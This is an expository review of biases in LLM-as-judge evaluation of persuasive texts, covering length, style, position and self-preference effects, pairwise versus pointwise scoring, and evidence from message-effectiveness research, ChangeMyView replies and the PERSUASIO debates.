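Length bias is a tendency to choose the longer text for its length rather than its content. Judges can also favour a confident or flattering tone. Swapping the order of the texts doesn't correct either tendency, because the favoured text keeps its advantage in both positions.

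*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested both ways of judging on chatbot answers. After a judge preferred one of two answers, an LLM rewrote the other to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. When four open models compared the answers directly, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately, their preference changed in about 9%. The three styles had almost the same effect.

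Tripathi and colleagues did not measure accuracy in this test, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake, and a scoring method too coarse to detect any rewriting would also rarely switch. Their second test used 400 instructions with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers in a pair followed every rule, so the right verdict was a tie, but one answer was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Judges scoring the answers separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. Judges comparing them directly called only 2% to 7% of pairs a tie, although the prompt allowed ties and told them to ignore length and order.

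These preferences are clearly errors if the question is whether an answer follows formatting rules, but less clearly so if the question is which text is more persuasive. The prompt for assertive rewriting asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive answers, so a judge of persuasiveness should often have switched to the rewritten answers. A researcher has to decide whether a confident tone is part of what the study measures before calling a preference for it a bias.

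### Text from the judge's own model family

LLMs also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work on this self-preference bias, including a possible explanation by Wataoka and colleagues. They found that LLM judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words the model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, and so does writing from closely related models.

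Self-preference matters whenever an LLM judge compares arguments by different models, or LLM arguments with human ones. If one company's model picks texts from its own model family in 60% of pairs, and another company's model picks the same texts in 45%, the 15-point gap may come from self-preference in one or both judges. The researcher can't tell from these figures which judge is closer to people's choices.

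Using a judge from a different model family from the writer avoids the most direct form of the bias. The *STATe-of-Thoughts* study, for example, had GPT-5-mini judge arguments written by a Qwen model. But if LLM writing is more familiar than human writing to all LLMs, a judge from another family will still overrate machine-written arguments.

### Errors that judges share

Adding judges helps cancel out the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. Suppose that in 75 of 100 pairs, every judge has an 80% chance of picking the more persuasive text. In the other 25, the less persuasive text is much longer, and each judge has only a 30% chance of picking correctly.

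| Judges | Correct on the 75 ordinary pairs | Correct on the 25 misleading pairs | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 30% | 68% |
| Majority of seven | 97% | 13% | 76% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The panel does better than a single judge overall, but it is wrong more often on the misleading pairs. Its votes on those pairs are also more one-sided, so the researcher may take them as strong evidence.

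Real judges share errors. The rewritten answers swayed all four of Tripathi and colleagues' models, with average switching rates of 32% to 38%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three models from different companies compared news summaries, and all leaned towards the second slot. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders for 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders for only one. The corresponding counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If each pair appeared in only one order, averaging the three judges would not remove the lean.

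High agreement between LLM judges, like that between the two best models in Ocampo and colleagues' test, is therefore weak evidence that their judgments are correct.

### Whether LLMs compare better than they score

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, found that comparison helped an LLM distinguish between similar texts. They ranked ten documents by writing style, then had GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, score each document from 1 to 10 and compare all 45 pairs. The Kendall correlation with the researchers' ranking was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for scores. Ignoring ties, comparison matched the researchers' order on about 40 of the 45 pairs and scoring on about 36. The result rests on one set of ten documents and the researchers' own taste, but people can reasonably differ about writing style, as they can about persuasiveness.

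Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the texts. They used 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer looks good but fails to follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of the LLM judges' choices that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing |
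|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Scoring probably did poorly on the ordinary pairs partly because whole-number scores often tie. But comparison also did better on another set of 358 mostly ordinary pairs, where Jeong and colleagues used finer scores. On the misleading pairs, scoring was better for every model, but the gap shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 to 2 points for GPT-4o, so comparison's weakness on such pairs may matter less with stronger judges.

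Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two texts together draws the model's attention to whatever differs most visibly, such as fluency. They read 100 explanations that GPT-3.5 gave before choosing the worse answer, and 64 of them accurately described the answers' weaknesses.

A pair in which the more persuasive text relies on a false statistic resembles a misleading pair, so comparison is risky if the researcher wants to know which argument is sounder. If the researcher wants to know which text most people will find persuasive, a judge swayed by fluency may be right, because fluency may sway people too. None of these experiments tested judgments of persuasiveness, so we can't tell from them which method suits it better.

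Comparing two texts side by side can also make a weaker judge less accurate than scoring each text separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both methods on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers to chat, safety and reasoning tasks. GPT-4o picked the right answer 90.5% of the time by comparing and 88.0% by scoring. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, reached 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model has to be fairly capable to make use of a second text.

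### Scoring has position effects too

Scoring one text at a time removes the two slots, but the order of the rubric can still bias the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that LLMs favour particular places in the rubric's list of scores and descriptions. They had six open models grade stories, summaries and chatbot answers while they varied the order of a five-point rubric so that every score appeared equally often in every place. Without position bias, a model would choose each place 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

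The bias affected which text won. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, averaging over different rubric orders instead of using the usual order changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. A consistent lean doesn't explain all of these changes, because GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affected the scores, changing a criterion's average by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

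A researcher who scores arguments on credibility, emotion and clarity in one prompt could face the same problem. Averaging over a few random orders recovered most of the available improvement in agreement with people, while repeating the same order ten times recovered only 8%.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested scoring on material closer to persuasion, argumentative essays by American school students, scored from 1 to 6 for writing quality. They changed each essay in ways that should not affect its score. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, a judge gave exactly the expected score.

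| Change to the essay | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Layout, such as blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | 35%, 40% and 52.5% in three tests |
| Paraphrase | 60% |
| Longer version | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% |
| No change, repeated request | 37.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout disturbs the judges more than wording does. But the judges matched the expected score only 37.5% of the time when the essay was unchanged, which is no better than most of the results for altered essays. The low figures may therefore come mostly from random variation or from disagreement about the original score. With about ten essays per test, differences of 10 or 15 percentage points could also be chance. The results show that exact scores on a six-point scale are unreliable, but not how much a paraphrase or a blank line shifts them.

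### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run both orders | Position bias | Twice as many prompts, and fewer clear winners |
| Match length | Length bias | Fewer usable pairs, or edited texts |
| Ask for reasons | Hasty choices by weaker judges | Longer outputs, and sometimes worse choices |
| Assess each text separately before comparing | Attention to surface differences | One extra prompt per text, and longer comparison prompts |
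| Mix judges from different companies | Random errors and some self-preference | Several times as many prompts, and shared errors remain |
| Use answer probabilities | Information lost when both orders are reduced to single verdicts | Access to the probabilities, or many repeated answers |

Telling the judge to ignore a feature is easy but has little effect. Tripathi and colleagues' judges preferred the restyled answers despite such an instruction, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, a warning about the order of the options reduced the bias by only 1%.

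The evidence on asking judges for reasons is mixed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends it as a way to reduce position bias, but Wang and colleagues found that written reasoning made severe position bias more common. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing between two answers on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. Wang and colleagues explain the harm as a loss of information, because a model that has written an argument for one answer becomes nearly certain of it, even if it was almost undecided before.

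Jeong and colleagues had more success when the model assessed each text separately and then compared the two with those assessments in the prompt. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o hardly improved. On the ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. The researcher can reuse each assessment, so 100 texts need only 100 extra prompts, even if the judge compares all 4,950 pairs.

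When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the texts, its answer probabilities can still show which text it favours. Suppose a judge gives Text B a 90% chance of being better when B comes first and a 40% chance when B comes second. The two verdicts would count as a tie, but the average probability is 65%, which favours B. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities before picking a winner raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counted as half right.

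Forcing a winner this way can make an uncertain judgment look certain, so it is better to keep the average probability. In a Bradley-Terry model, for example, B could receive 0.65 of a win and its opponent 0.35. The main obstacle is that some companies don't publish their models' probabilities. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their study partly for this reason.

Mixing judges helps less than one would expect from the number of models. Dev and colleagues also tested panels on a different task, detecting harmful behaviour in records of AI agents, and the best panel of three was right 90.6% of the time, the same as the best single judge. Researchers need some human comparisons to correct errors that all the judges share. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that first estimates each judge's order effect and then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' combined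 scores closer to people's preferences.

### Why length is harder to correct for persuasion

A text's position in the comparison has nothing to do with its quality, so researchers can safely remove the whole effect of position. They can't safely do the same for length, because a longer argument may contain more reasons, more evidence or answers to more objections. Evidence from online discussions suggests that longer replies change more views.

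Suppose an editor doubles the length of Text A, which argues that free buses are faster. She could repeat the point in different words or add that the city would save the cost of its ticket machines. Only the second version gives readers a new reason to support free buses, but a correction that penalises length treats both alike because they are equally long.

The usual remedies for length bias have drawbacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests cutting texts to a fixed length before judging them, which could remove an argument's conclusion or best example. Toledo and colleagues compared only texts of similar length, which leaves the texts intact but doesn't show whether writing more would help.

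A better standard for an LLM judge's length bias is how much people prefer longer texts, because the judge is meant to predict their choices. Suppose that when two texts are similar except in length, people choose the longer one 65% of the time and the LLM chooses it 75% of the time. Those rates correspond to Elo leads for the longer text of about 108 points with people and 191 with the LLM. Removing the whole length effect would subtract about 191 points, although only about 83 of them are the LLM's error.

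Researchers can measure an LLM judge's length bias by having people and the LLM judge the same pairs, including some in which one text is only a padded version of the other. The LLM has a length bias if it prefers the padded versions more often than people do. This test requires new human judgments, and correcting for the bias only brings the LLM closer to what people find persuasive. If people also overrate long texts, the corrected judge will too.

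## Whether the text that wins changes more minds

Most judges may pick Text B over Text A even if Text A persuades more readers to support free buses. Health campaign researchers have argued about this gap for years, because campaign designers often choose between draft messages by asking people which ones seem effective. In the largest review of such choices, the preferred message was more persuasive in 58% of cases, close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

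### Measuring persuasion directly

To find out which text persuades more, a researcher could ask 900 people to rate their support for free buses from 0 to 100. She would then randomly give 300 of them Text A, 300 Text B and 300 a text about gardening, and ask everyone the same question again.

| Text | Average support before | Average support after | Change | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
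| Text A | 50 | 57 | +7 | +5 |
| Text B | 50 | 55 | +5 | +3 |
| Gardening | 50 | 52 | +2 | – |

Random assignment makes the three groups alike on average before they read. If people chose their own text, those who already cared about low-paid workers might choose Text B, and the researcher couldn't separate the text's effect from differences between readers. Support rose by 2 points in the gardening group, which read no argument about buses, perhaps because of a news story or because the first survey made people think about fares. Subtracting those 2 points from the 7-point rise in Text A's group leaves an effect of 5 points.

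With random assignment, the researcher could skip the first survey and compare only the final answers. But the first survey removes a lot of noise, since she can compare each person's final answer with their first. Some people may repeat their first answer to look consistent, though, which would hide part of the effect.

Each person can test only one text. Once Maria has read Text A, her view of free buses may have changed, so her reaction to Text B no longer shows what Text B would have done alone. A pairwise judge has to read both texts, so the judges' own changes of mind can't show which text is more persuasive. Researchers have cited several studies in support of judging messages by how effective they seem, but these studies couldn't show which ad worked better. In some, every participant saw the same materials, and in others each participant saw several ads before saying whether they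 intended to quit smoking.

People can say they support free buses without giving anything up, so a stricter experiment measures what they do, such as whether they sign a petition or donate some of their study payment to a campaign. The choice of outcome may make little difference to how messages rank, though. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared effects within 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation. The messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

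The main obstacle is cost. Suppose changes in support have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting the 2-point difference between Text A and Text B with 80% probability then takes about 1,570 readers for each text. With 300 each, the probability is about 23%. By contrast, if two-thirds of people find Text B more persuasive, about 65 judges are enough to detect that preference with 80% probability. A pairwise comparison that reliably identified the text that changes more minds would save a great deal of money.

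### Why a correlation across readers isn't enough

The best-known evidence for judging messages by how effective they seem comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), a meta-analysis that pooled 40 results from earlier studies. It found a correlation of 0.41, adjusted upwards for measurement error, between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. Ratings therefore account for roughly a sixth of the variation in attitudes (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Dillard and colleagues concluded that the ratings are valuable for testing draft messages, but left open whether the ratings are biased and whether they cause the attitudes.

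People who already agree with a message tend to rate it as more effective, which could produce such a correlation without any persuasion. In several studies of anti-smoking ads, smokers who wanted to quit, or had tried to before, rated the ads higher than committed smokers did. They are also more likely to quit later, so their ratings would predict quitting even if the ads had no effect.

*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* fitted causal models to people's reactions to messages that use fear. In two samples of about 200 people, a model in which perceived effectiveness led to persuasion fitted the data better than one in which persuasion led to perceived effectiveness. But the study measured everything at one time in these samples, which makes causal order hard to establish, and a third factor such as prior agreement could still cause both.

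Even if a reader's rating had a perfect causal link to that reader's change of view, this would not show that ratings rank two texts correctly. Suppose four people read Text A and four others read Text B. Each person rates the text out of 10, and the researcher measures how much their support for free buses changes.

| Reader | Rating of Text A | Change in support | Rating of Text B | Change in support |
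|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rating | 4 | +4 | 6 | +2 |
| Second lowest | 5 | +6 | 7 | +4 |
| Second highest | 6 | +8 | 8 | +6 |
| Highest rating | 7 | +10 | 9 | +8 |
| Average | 5.5 | +7 | 7.5 | +5 |

Among readers of the same text, each extra rating point goes with 2 extra points of support, so the correlation within each text is 1. Across all eight readers it is 0.41, the same as in the meta-analysis. But Text B has the higher average rating and Text A moved readers further, so a campaign that chose the better-rated text would choose the wrong one.

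This can happen because a correlation doesn't depend on averages. If every reader of Text B had given it 3 points fewer, the correlation within that text would still be 1, but the order of the two average ratings would reverse. To test whether ratings rank messages correctly, researchers need a correlation across messages, in which each message contributes one average rating and one average effect. In 2018, O'Keefe treated a strong correlation across readers as evidence about ranking, but he withdrew the claim in 2019.

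Pairwise comparison removes differences in how generously judges rate, but it doesn't measure how much a text changes minds. People may really prefer Text B even if Text A has a larger effect on their support for free buses.

### How often the preferred message persuades more

O'Keefe's 2018 review collected 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both judgments of effectiveness and measurements of actual effects. The message that people judged more effective was the more persuasive one in 58% of them, which is not significantly different from chance. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% (chance) to 66%.

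He also calculated the correlation across messages in 35 studies, which averaged −0.05, effectively zero. That looks worse than 58%, because judgments that are right more often than wrong should produce a positive correlation. Part of the discrepancy probably arises because a study with many messages supplies many pairs but only one correlation.

The hit rate may understate how good the judgments are, because the experiments that decided which message was more persuasive were imprecise. If the free-bus experiment had only 100 readers for each text, text A, the more persuasive one, would come out ahead in about 76% of such experiments. A judge who was always right would then have a hit rate of 76%, and a judge who was right 65% of the time would have a hit rate of 58%. But noise can't explain an average correlation near zero, because it weakens a positive correlation but leaves it positive.

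The review drew replies in the same journal. Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. But a measure can be efficient and give consistent results without being valid for ranking messages. That validity depends on the correlation across messages, where the evidence is weakest. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to the real-world success of public health campaigns, but a successful campaign doesn't show that the drafts its designers rejected would have done worse.

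Later experiments give some support to Cappella's side. *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial in which 1,514 American adolescents were randomly assigned to watch either vaping-prevention ads or control videos. The researchers measured the adolescents' susceptibility to vaping at four visits and asked them two kinds of question about the videos. One kind, on "effects perceptions", concerned a video's potential to influence behaviour. The other, on "message perceptions", concerned its potential to get people to process its message.

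At the first visit, the ads got higher ratings than the control videos for both message perceptions and effects perceptions. At the last visit, the adolescents who had seen the ads were less susceptible to vaping. Ratings at the first visit also predicted susceptibility at all four visits. In the statistical analysis, effects perceptions accounted for all of the ads' influence (a coefficient of −0.30), while message perceptions accounted for only a small part (−0.04).

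The trial compared ads designed to discourage vaping with control videos, so it did not involve ranking rival messages. A judge who can tell an argument from an unrelated text may still be unable to tell which of two arguments will work better. The mediation result is also open to doubt, because Ma and colleagues randomised the videos but not the ratings. An adolescent might say an ad would influence her because she had already turned against vaping.

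In a pairwise comparison, asking "Which text would make you more likely to support free buses?" is closer to measuring an effects perception, and asking "Which is the more persuasive text?" may be closer to measuring a message perception. If the difference Ma and colleagues found also holds for choices between rival texts, the first wording should predict actual persuasion better.

The evidence from politics is less encouraging. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals' predictions with those of the general public. According to AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, both groups did barely better than chance at identifying which of 172 written political messages were more persuasive. Their task was close to asking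 pairwise judges which text would convince most people. The professionals' experience didn't help them, so a panel of more expert judges is unlikely to solve the problem.

Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock came to a similar conclusion in the *American Political Science Review* after analysing a complete archive of advertising experiments, published or not. Some ads persuaded people more than others, but the differences were small. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive predicted these differences only to a limited extent, and what worked depended on the context. Small differences are hard to predict, and they limit how much persuasion a campaign loses by choosing the weaker ad, though even a small loss may matter to a campaign that shows an ad to millions of people.

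### What a delta records

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView offers a different kind of evidence, because posters award a delta to replies that change their view. Chenhao Tan, Vlad Niculae and colleagues collected the forum's discussions in *Winning Arguments* (2016) and built a prediction task from them, in which a program has to pick which of two replies to the same post earned a delta.

The labels in this pairwise comparison are better than most because they come from the person the replies were trying to persuade, not from an onlooker. Both replies address the same post, so a judge can't pick the winner from the topic or from how stubborn the poster seems.

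A delta is still weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Nobody assigns replies to posters at random, and the posters have volunteered to have their views challenged. A poster who has already given a delta may not give another to a later reply that makes the same point, and may not read every reply with equal care. A delta also doesn't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal.

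### Eight LLMs and 6,032 replies

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used the ChangeMyView collection to test whether LLMs respond to arguments as people do. They took 2,262 posts on which at least one direct reply had earned a delta without any further discussion. They matched each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful one from the same discussion, which gave 3,016 pairs.

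Each of eight LLMs read a post and a single reply, took the role of the poster, and answered yes or no to whether the reply had changed its view. The replies came in pairs, but the models never compared them, so the study tests absolute judgment, as did the yes-or-no questions that Toledo and colleagues asked about single arguments.

The models' answers matched the posters' deltas on 53.9% of replies for GPT-4o-mini, the worst model, and 58.9% for GPT-5.5, the best. Because half of the replies were successful, Cohen's kappa equals 1 minus twice the error rate, which gives 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

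The models differed much more in the kinds of error they made than in their total errors. The table shows errors as a share of all replies for three of the models.

| Model | Said no to a successful reply | Said yes to an unsuccessful reply | All errors | Replies it said yes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 8.0% | 37.6% | 45.6% | 80% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.7% | 21.8% | 43.5% | 50% |
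| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | 13.4% | 44.3% | 33% |

Gemini accepted four in five replies and GLM rejected two in three, but they were wrong about equally often. Random variation explains little of this, because most of the models gave consistent answers. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, agreement between runs (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.74 to 0.90 for seven of the models and 0.44 for the exception, MiniMax.

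The models agreed with one another more than with people. Kappa between two models ranged from 0.190 (GLM and Gemini) to 0.548 (GLM and Qwen2.5-72B). The lowest of these is only slightly above 0.178, the highest kappa between the models and the posters. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's, which would also fit Ocampo and colleagues' results.

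Some of the gap must come from the deltas. Each delta is one poster's decision and depends partly on what that person happened to read and when. The study also counted only deltas awarded directly, so its unsuccessful replies include some that started a conversation in which the poster later changed their mind. Even a perfect judge of arguments would predict many of these cases wrongly. The study didn't ask other people to predict the deltas, so we don't know whether they would have done better than 59%. The results for political messages give some reason to doubt that they would have.

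The subject of the post made no difference. Agreement was about the same for claims of fact, value judgments and policy proposals.

### The cues that people and models weigh differently

Chen and colleagues measured nine features of each post and reply and tested which were associated with a delta and which with a yes from the models. The table gives eight of the odds ratios. A value above 1 means the feature is associated with more success, and a value below 1 with less.

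| Feature | Posters' deltas | LLMs' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lists or similar formatting in the reply | 1.06 (just misses significance) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
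| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |
| Longer post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The clearest disagreement is that posters gave more deltas to replies whose vocabulary differed from the post's, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. A poster who has already thought about the usual arguments may be moved only by one that hadn't occurred to them, whereas a model that has just read the post may treat a reply that repeats its terms as more relevant. If so, an LLM judge will tend to undervalue arguments that approach a question in an unexpected way.

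Some of the other differences are weaker than they look. The odds ratios for formatting are almost identical, 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models, although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to it. The models' result is statistically significant mainly because the analysis pooled eight model judgments of every reply, which makes small effects easier to detect.

The two features of the post need to be interpreted differently because every pair contains one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post, so long and short posts have the same success rate in these data. The 0.95 for people can arise only because the analysis also adjusts for the features of the reply, and it isn't good evidence that longer posts are harder to overturn. The models' 0.83 does show that they answered "no" more often when the post was long, which must have lowered their accuracy.

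Length had the largest effect on both people and models. The models did not prefer long replies more than people did. The odds ratio for length was slightly lower for the models' judgments than for deltas, so a correction that removed the whole effect of length would have made the models worse at predicting which replies succeed. But the models judged one reply at a time, and they may react more strongly to length when comparing two replies. The effect of length is also hard to separate from the effects of related features. In a second analysis with 40 features, including the number of sentences and paragraphs, word count had no significant effect of its own for people or models.

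GPT-5.1 labelled the replies according to whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Replies that combined all three did best, earning a delta 57% of the time and a yes from the models 66% of the time on average. Purely emotional replies earned a delta 42% of the time but a yes only 24% of the time, and Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs undervalue emotional appeals. This is plausible but needs more cases. Only about 60 replies, 1% of the total, relied on emotion alone, so their true delta rate could be between about 30% and 54%. Replies that relied on credibility alone succeeded 31% of the time, but there were only about a dozen of them.

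### Why a choice between two replies might do better

Chen and colleagues also prompted the same models to act as outside observers and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight models answered yes less often. Gemini's share of yes answers fell from 80% to 20%, but it distinguished replies that had changed the poster's view from those that had not about as well as before, with an error rate of 46.8% compared with 45.6%.

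Pairwise comparison would remove this difference, as it does between harsh and lenient human judges, because a model that has to choose one reply can't answer yes to both.

Thurstone's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose that a model's impressions of replies follow a normal distribution, with a higher average for the successful ones, and that the model says yes whenever an impression passes some threshold. The share of successful and unsuccessful replies that it accepts then determines how far apart the two averages are. Gemini accepted 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones, which puts the averages about 0.31 standard deviations apart. Thurstone's formula converts this gap into the chance of choosing the successful reply from a pair:

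Φ(0.31 / √2) ≈ 0.59

The same calculation gives 59% for both MiniMax and GLM. The three models seem equally good at telling replies apart, although their accuracy on single replies ranged from 54% to 57%. GPT-5.5 would reach at least 62%.

These estimates could be too low because a model's reaction to the post adds noise when it judges single replies, as the effect of long posts shows. That noise cancels in a direct choice, since both replies answer the same post. The estimates could also be too high, because comparing texts side by side introduces position bias and makes models more sensitive to style. The existing data could settle this. If each model chose between the two replies in all 3,016 pairs, in both orders, the margin of error on its accuracy would be under 2 percentage points.

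## Comparing long conversations

A reply on ChangeMyView is one text by one writer. In a conversation, the listener asks questions, objects or changes the subject, and the persuader has to respond. Conversations are worth studying because several studies reviewed in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* found that a multi-turn exchange can persuade more than a one-way message. But a judge comparing two conversations also reads what the two listeners say, which can affect her choice as much as what the persuaders say.

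### Two conversations about free buses

Ana and Ben each try to persuade one person that the city should make its buses free.

> **Conversation A.** Ana tells Leo that free buses are faster because nobody has to stop and pay the driver. Leo says he had never thought of that, and his bus is always late. Ana adds that free travel would help people on low wages. "That's true," says Leo. "You've convinced me."

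> **Conversation B.** Ben tells Ruth that free buses are faster. Ruth answers that almost everyone pays by card now, which takes a second. Ben agrees, but says the few who pay in cash hold up everyone else at the busiest stops. Ruth asks who would replace the lost fares. Ben says the city already spends part of that money on ticket machines and inspectors, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Ruth says that she wants to see the figures, but that it's a better idea than she had thought.

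Suppose a researcher asked two listeners to rate their support for free buses from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Leo, who talked to Ana, went from 70 to 75, and Ruth, who talked to Ben, went from 20 to 35. Ben's conversation changed its listener's rating three times as much, but many judges would pick Ana because Leo says she convinced him.

Even the measured change doesn't show that Ben is the better persuader. Leo could have risen by at most 30 points, while Ruth could have risen by 80. We also don't know how Ana would have handled Ruth's objections, because Leo never raised any. A study has to tell its judges whether to decide which conversation persuaded its listener more or which speaker is the better persuader.

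### How much the listener can matter

The Bradley-Terry model gives each persuader a strength, and a researcher can extend it by giving each listener a value η for how good that listener makes a persuader look:

log-odds that a judge picks A = (λ_Ana − λ_Ben) + (η_Leo − η_Ruth)

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally persuasive, but Ana talks to Leo and Ben talks to Ruth. If the listener term η is 0.69 higher for Leo than for Ruth, judges will pick Ana two times in three. A model without listener terms would rate Ana 120 Elo points above Ben, although the difference is due entirely to their listeners. Having more people judge the same two conversations would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

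A listener who agrees easily doesn't always make the persuader look better. Ruth's objections gave Ben a chance to answer them well, and some judges will find that more impressive than Ana's easy win. So the researcher can't correct for the listener by marking down every persuader whose listener agreed easily.

Randomly assigning many listeners to each persuader balances out differences between listeners on average. Without random assignment, these differences cancel only if both persuaders talk to the same person, and that person's view may have changed by the second conversation.

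### Turns, length and "you've convinced me"

Turns at the same position in two conversations respond to different things. Ana's second turn follows an agreement and adds a new point, while Ben's answers an objection. Ana's point about low wages would have been a poor answer to Ruth's remark about cards, so comparing the two turns directly would be unfair.

Length is also harder to interpret in a conversation than in a single text. Conversation A is short because Leo agreed quickly, but another listener might have ended it just as quickly because they were bored.

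Leo's last line causes a different problem because it reveals the outcome. An LLM judge could predict attitude change well by looking for sentences like "You've convinced me", without assessing anything Ana said. The single-reply tests on ChangeMyView avoided this because they showed the models the reply but not the poster's answer to it.

Whether the judge should see the listener's replies depends on the purpose of the study. If a researcher wants to sort old transcripts by whether the listener changed their mind, the replies are useful evidence, though some people will say they agree out of politeness. If she wants to compare persuaders, she should hide any words that reveal the result. Deleting the listener's last line isn't enough, since an earlier reply such as "I had never thought of that" also hints at the result. But deleting everything the listener says can leave the persuader agreeing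 with an objection that the judge can't see.

### The PERSUASIO debates

The largest pairwise comparison of persuaders in conversation uses PERSUASIO, a platform on which people and LLMs debate under formal rules. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* describes 192 debates on the trade-offs of government intervention in UK healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between two LLMs, 36 between a person and an LLM, and 12 between two people.

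Thirteen of the 22 debaters were computer science students at the University of Liverpool, who argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions and did not know whether their opponent was human. The other nine were versions of three LLMs, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had a plain version, a "multi-agent" version that split the work of writing a reply among several prompts, and a multi-agent version that also retrieved examples from a collection of political arguments. Turns could have up to five sentences. A debate with no winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person took part, was a draw.

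The researchers drew six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 possible pairs of debaters, which gave 1,386 comparisons. Each excerpt was four consecutive turns. The two excerpts in a pair came from different debates, but Speaker A, the person or model being judged, took the same political side in both. Seven crowdworkers read each pair and said which Speaker A had presented the more persuasive arguments, or that both were equally persuasive. In all, 3,234 people made 9,702 judgments.

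The crowdworkers agreed only a little, with an alpha of 0.188, and even less about how confident they were (0.04). But each pair of debaters received 42 votes, and the ranking the researchers fitted to those votes was clear, with the nine LLM versions in the top nine places.

The researchers also ranked the debaters by who won under the formal rules. The rules, from work by the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken, classify every sentence as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving reasons, asking a question, conceding or retracting. A debater wins if the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or withdraws their own. The table shows seven of the 22 debaters.

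| Debater | Rank by crowdworkers' choices | Rank under formal rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, multi-agent with retrieval | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, multi-agent with retrieval | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium, plain | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

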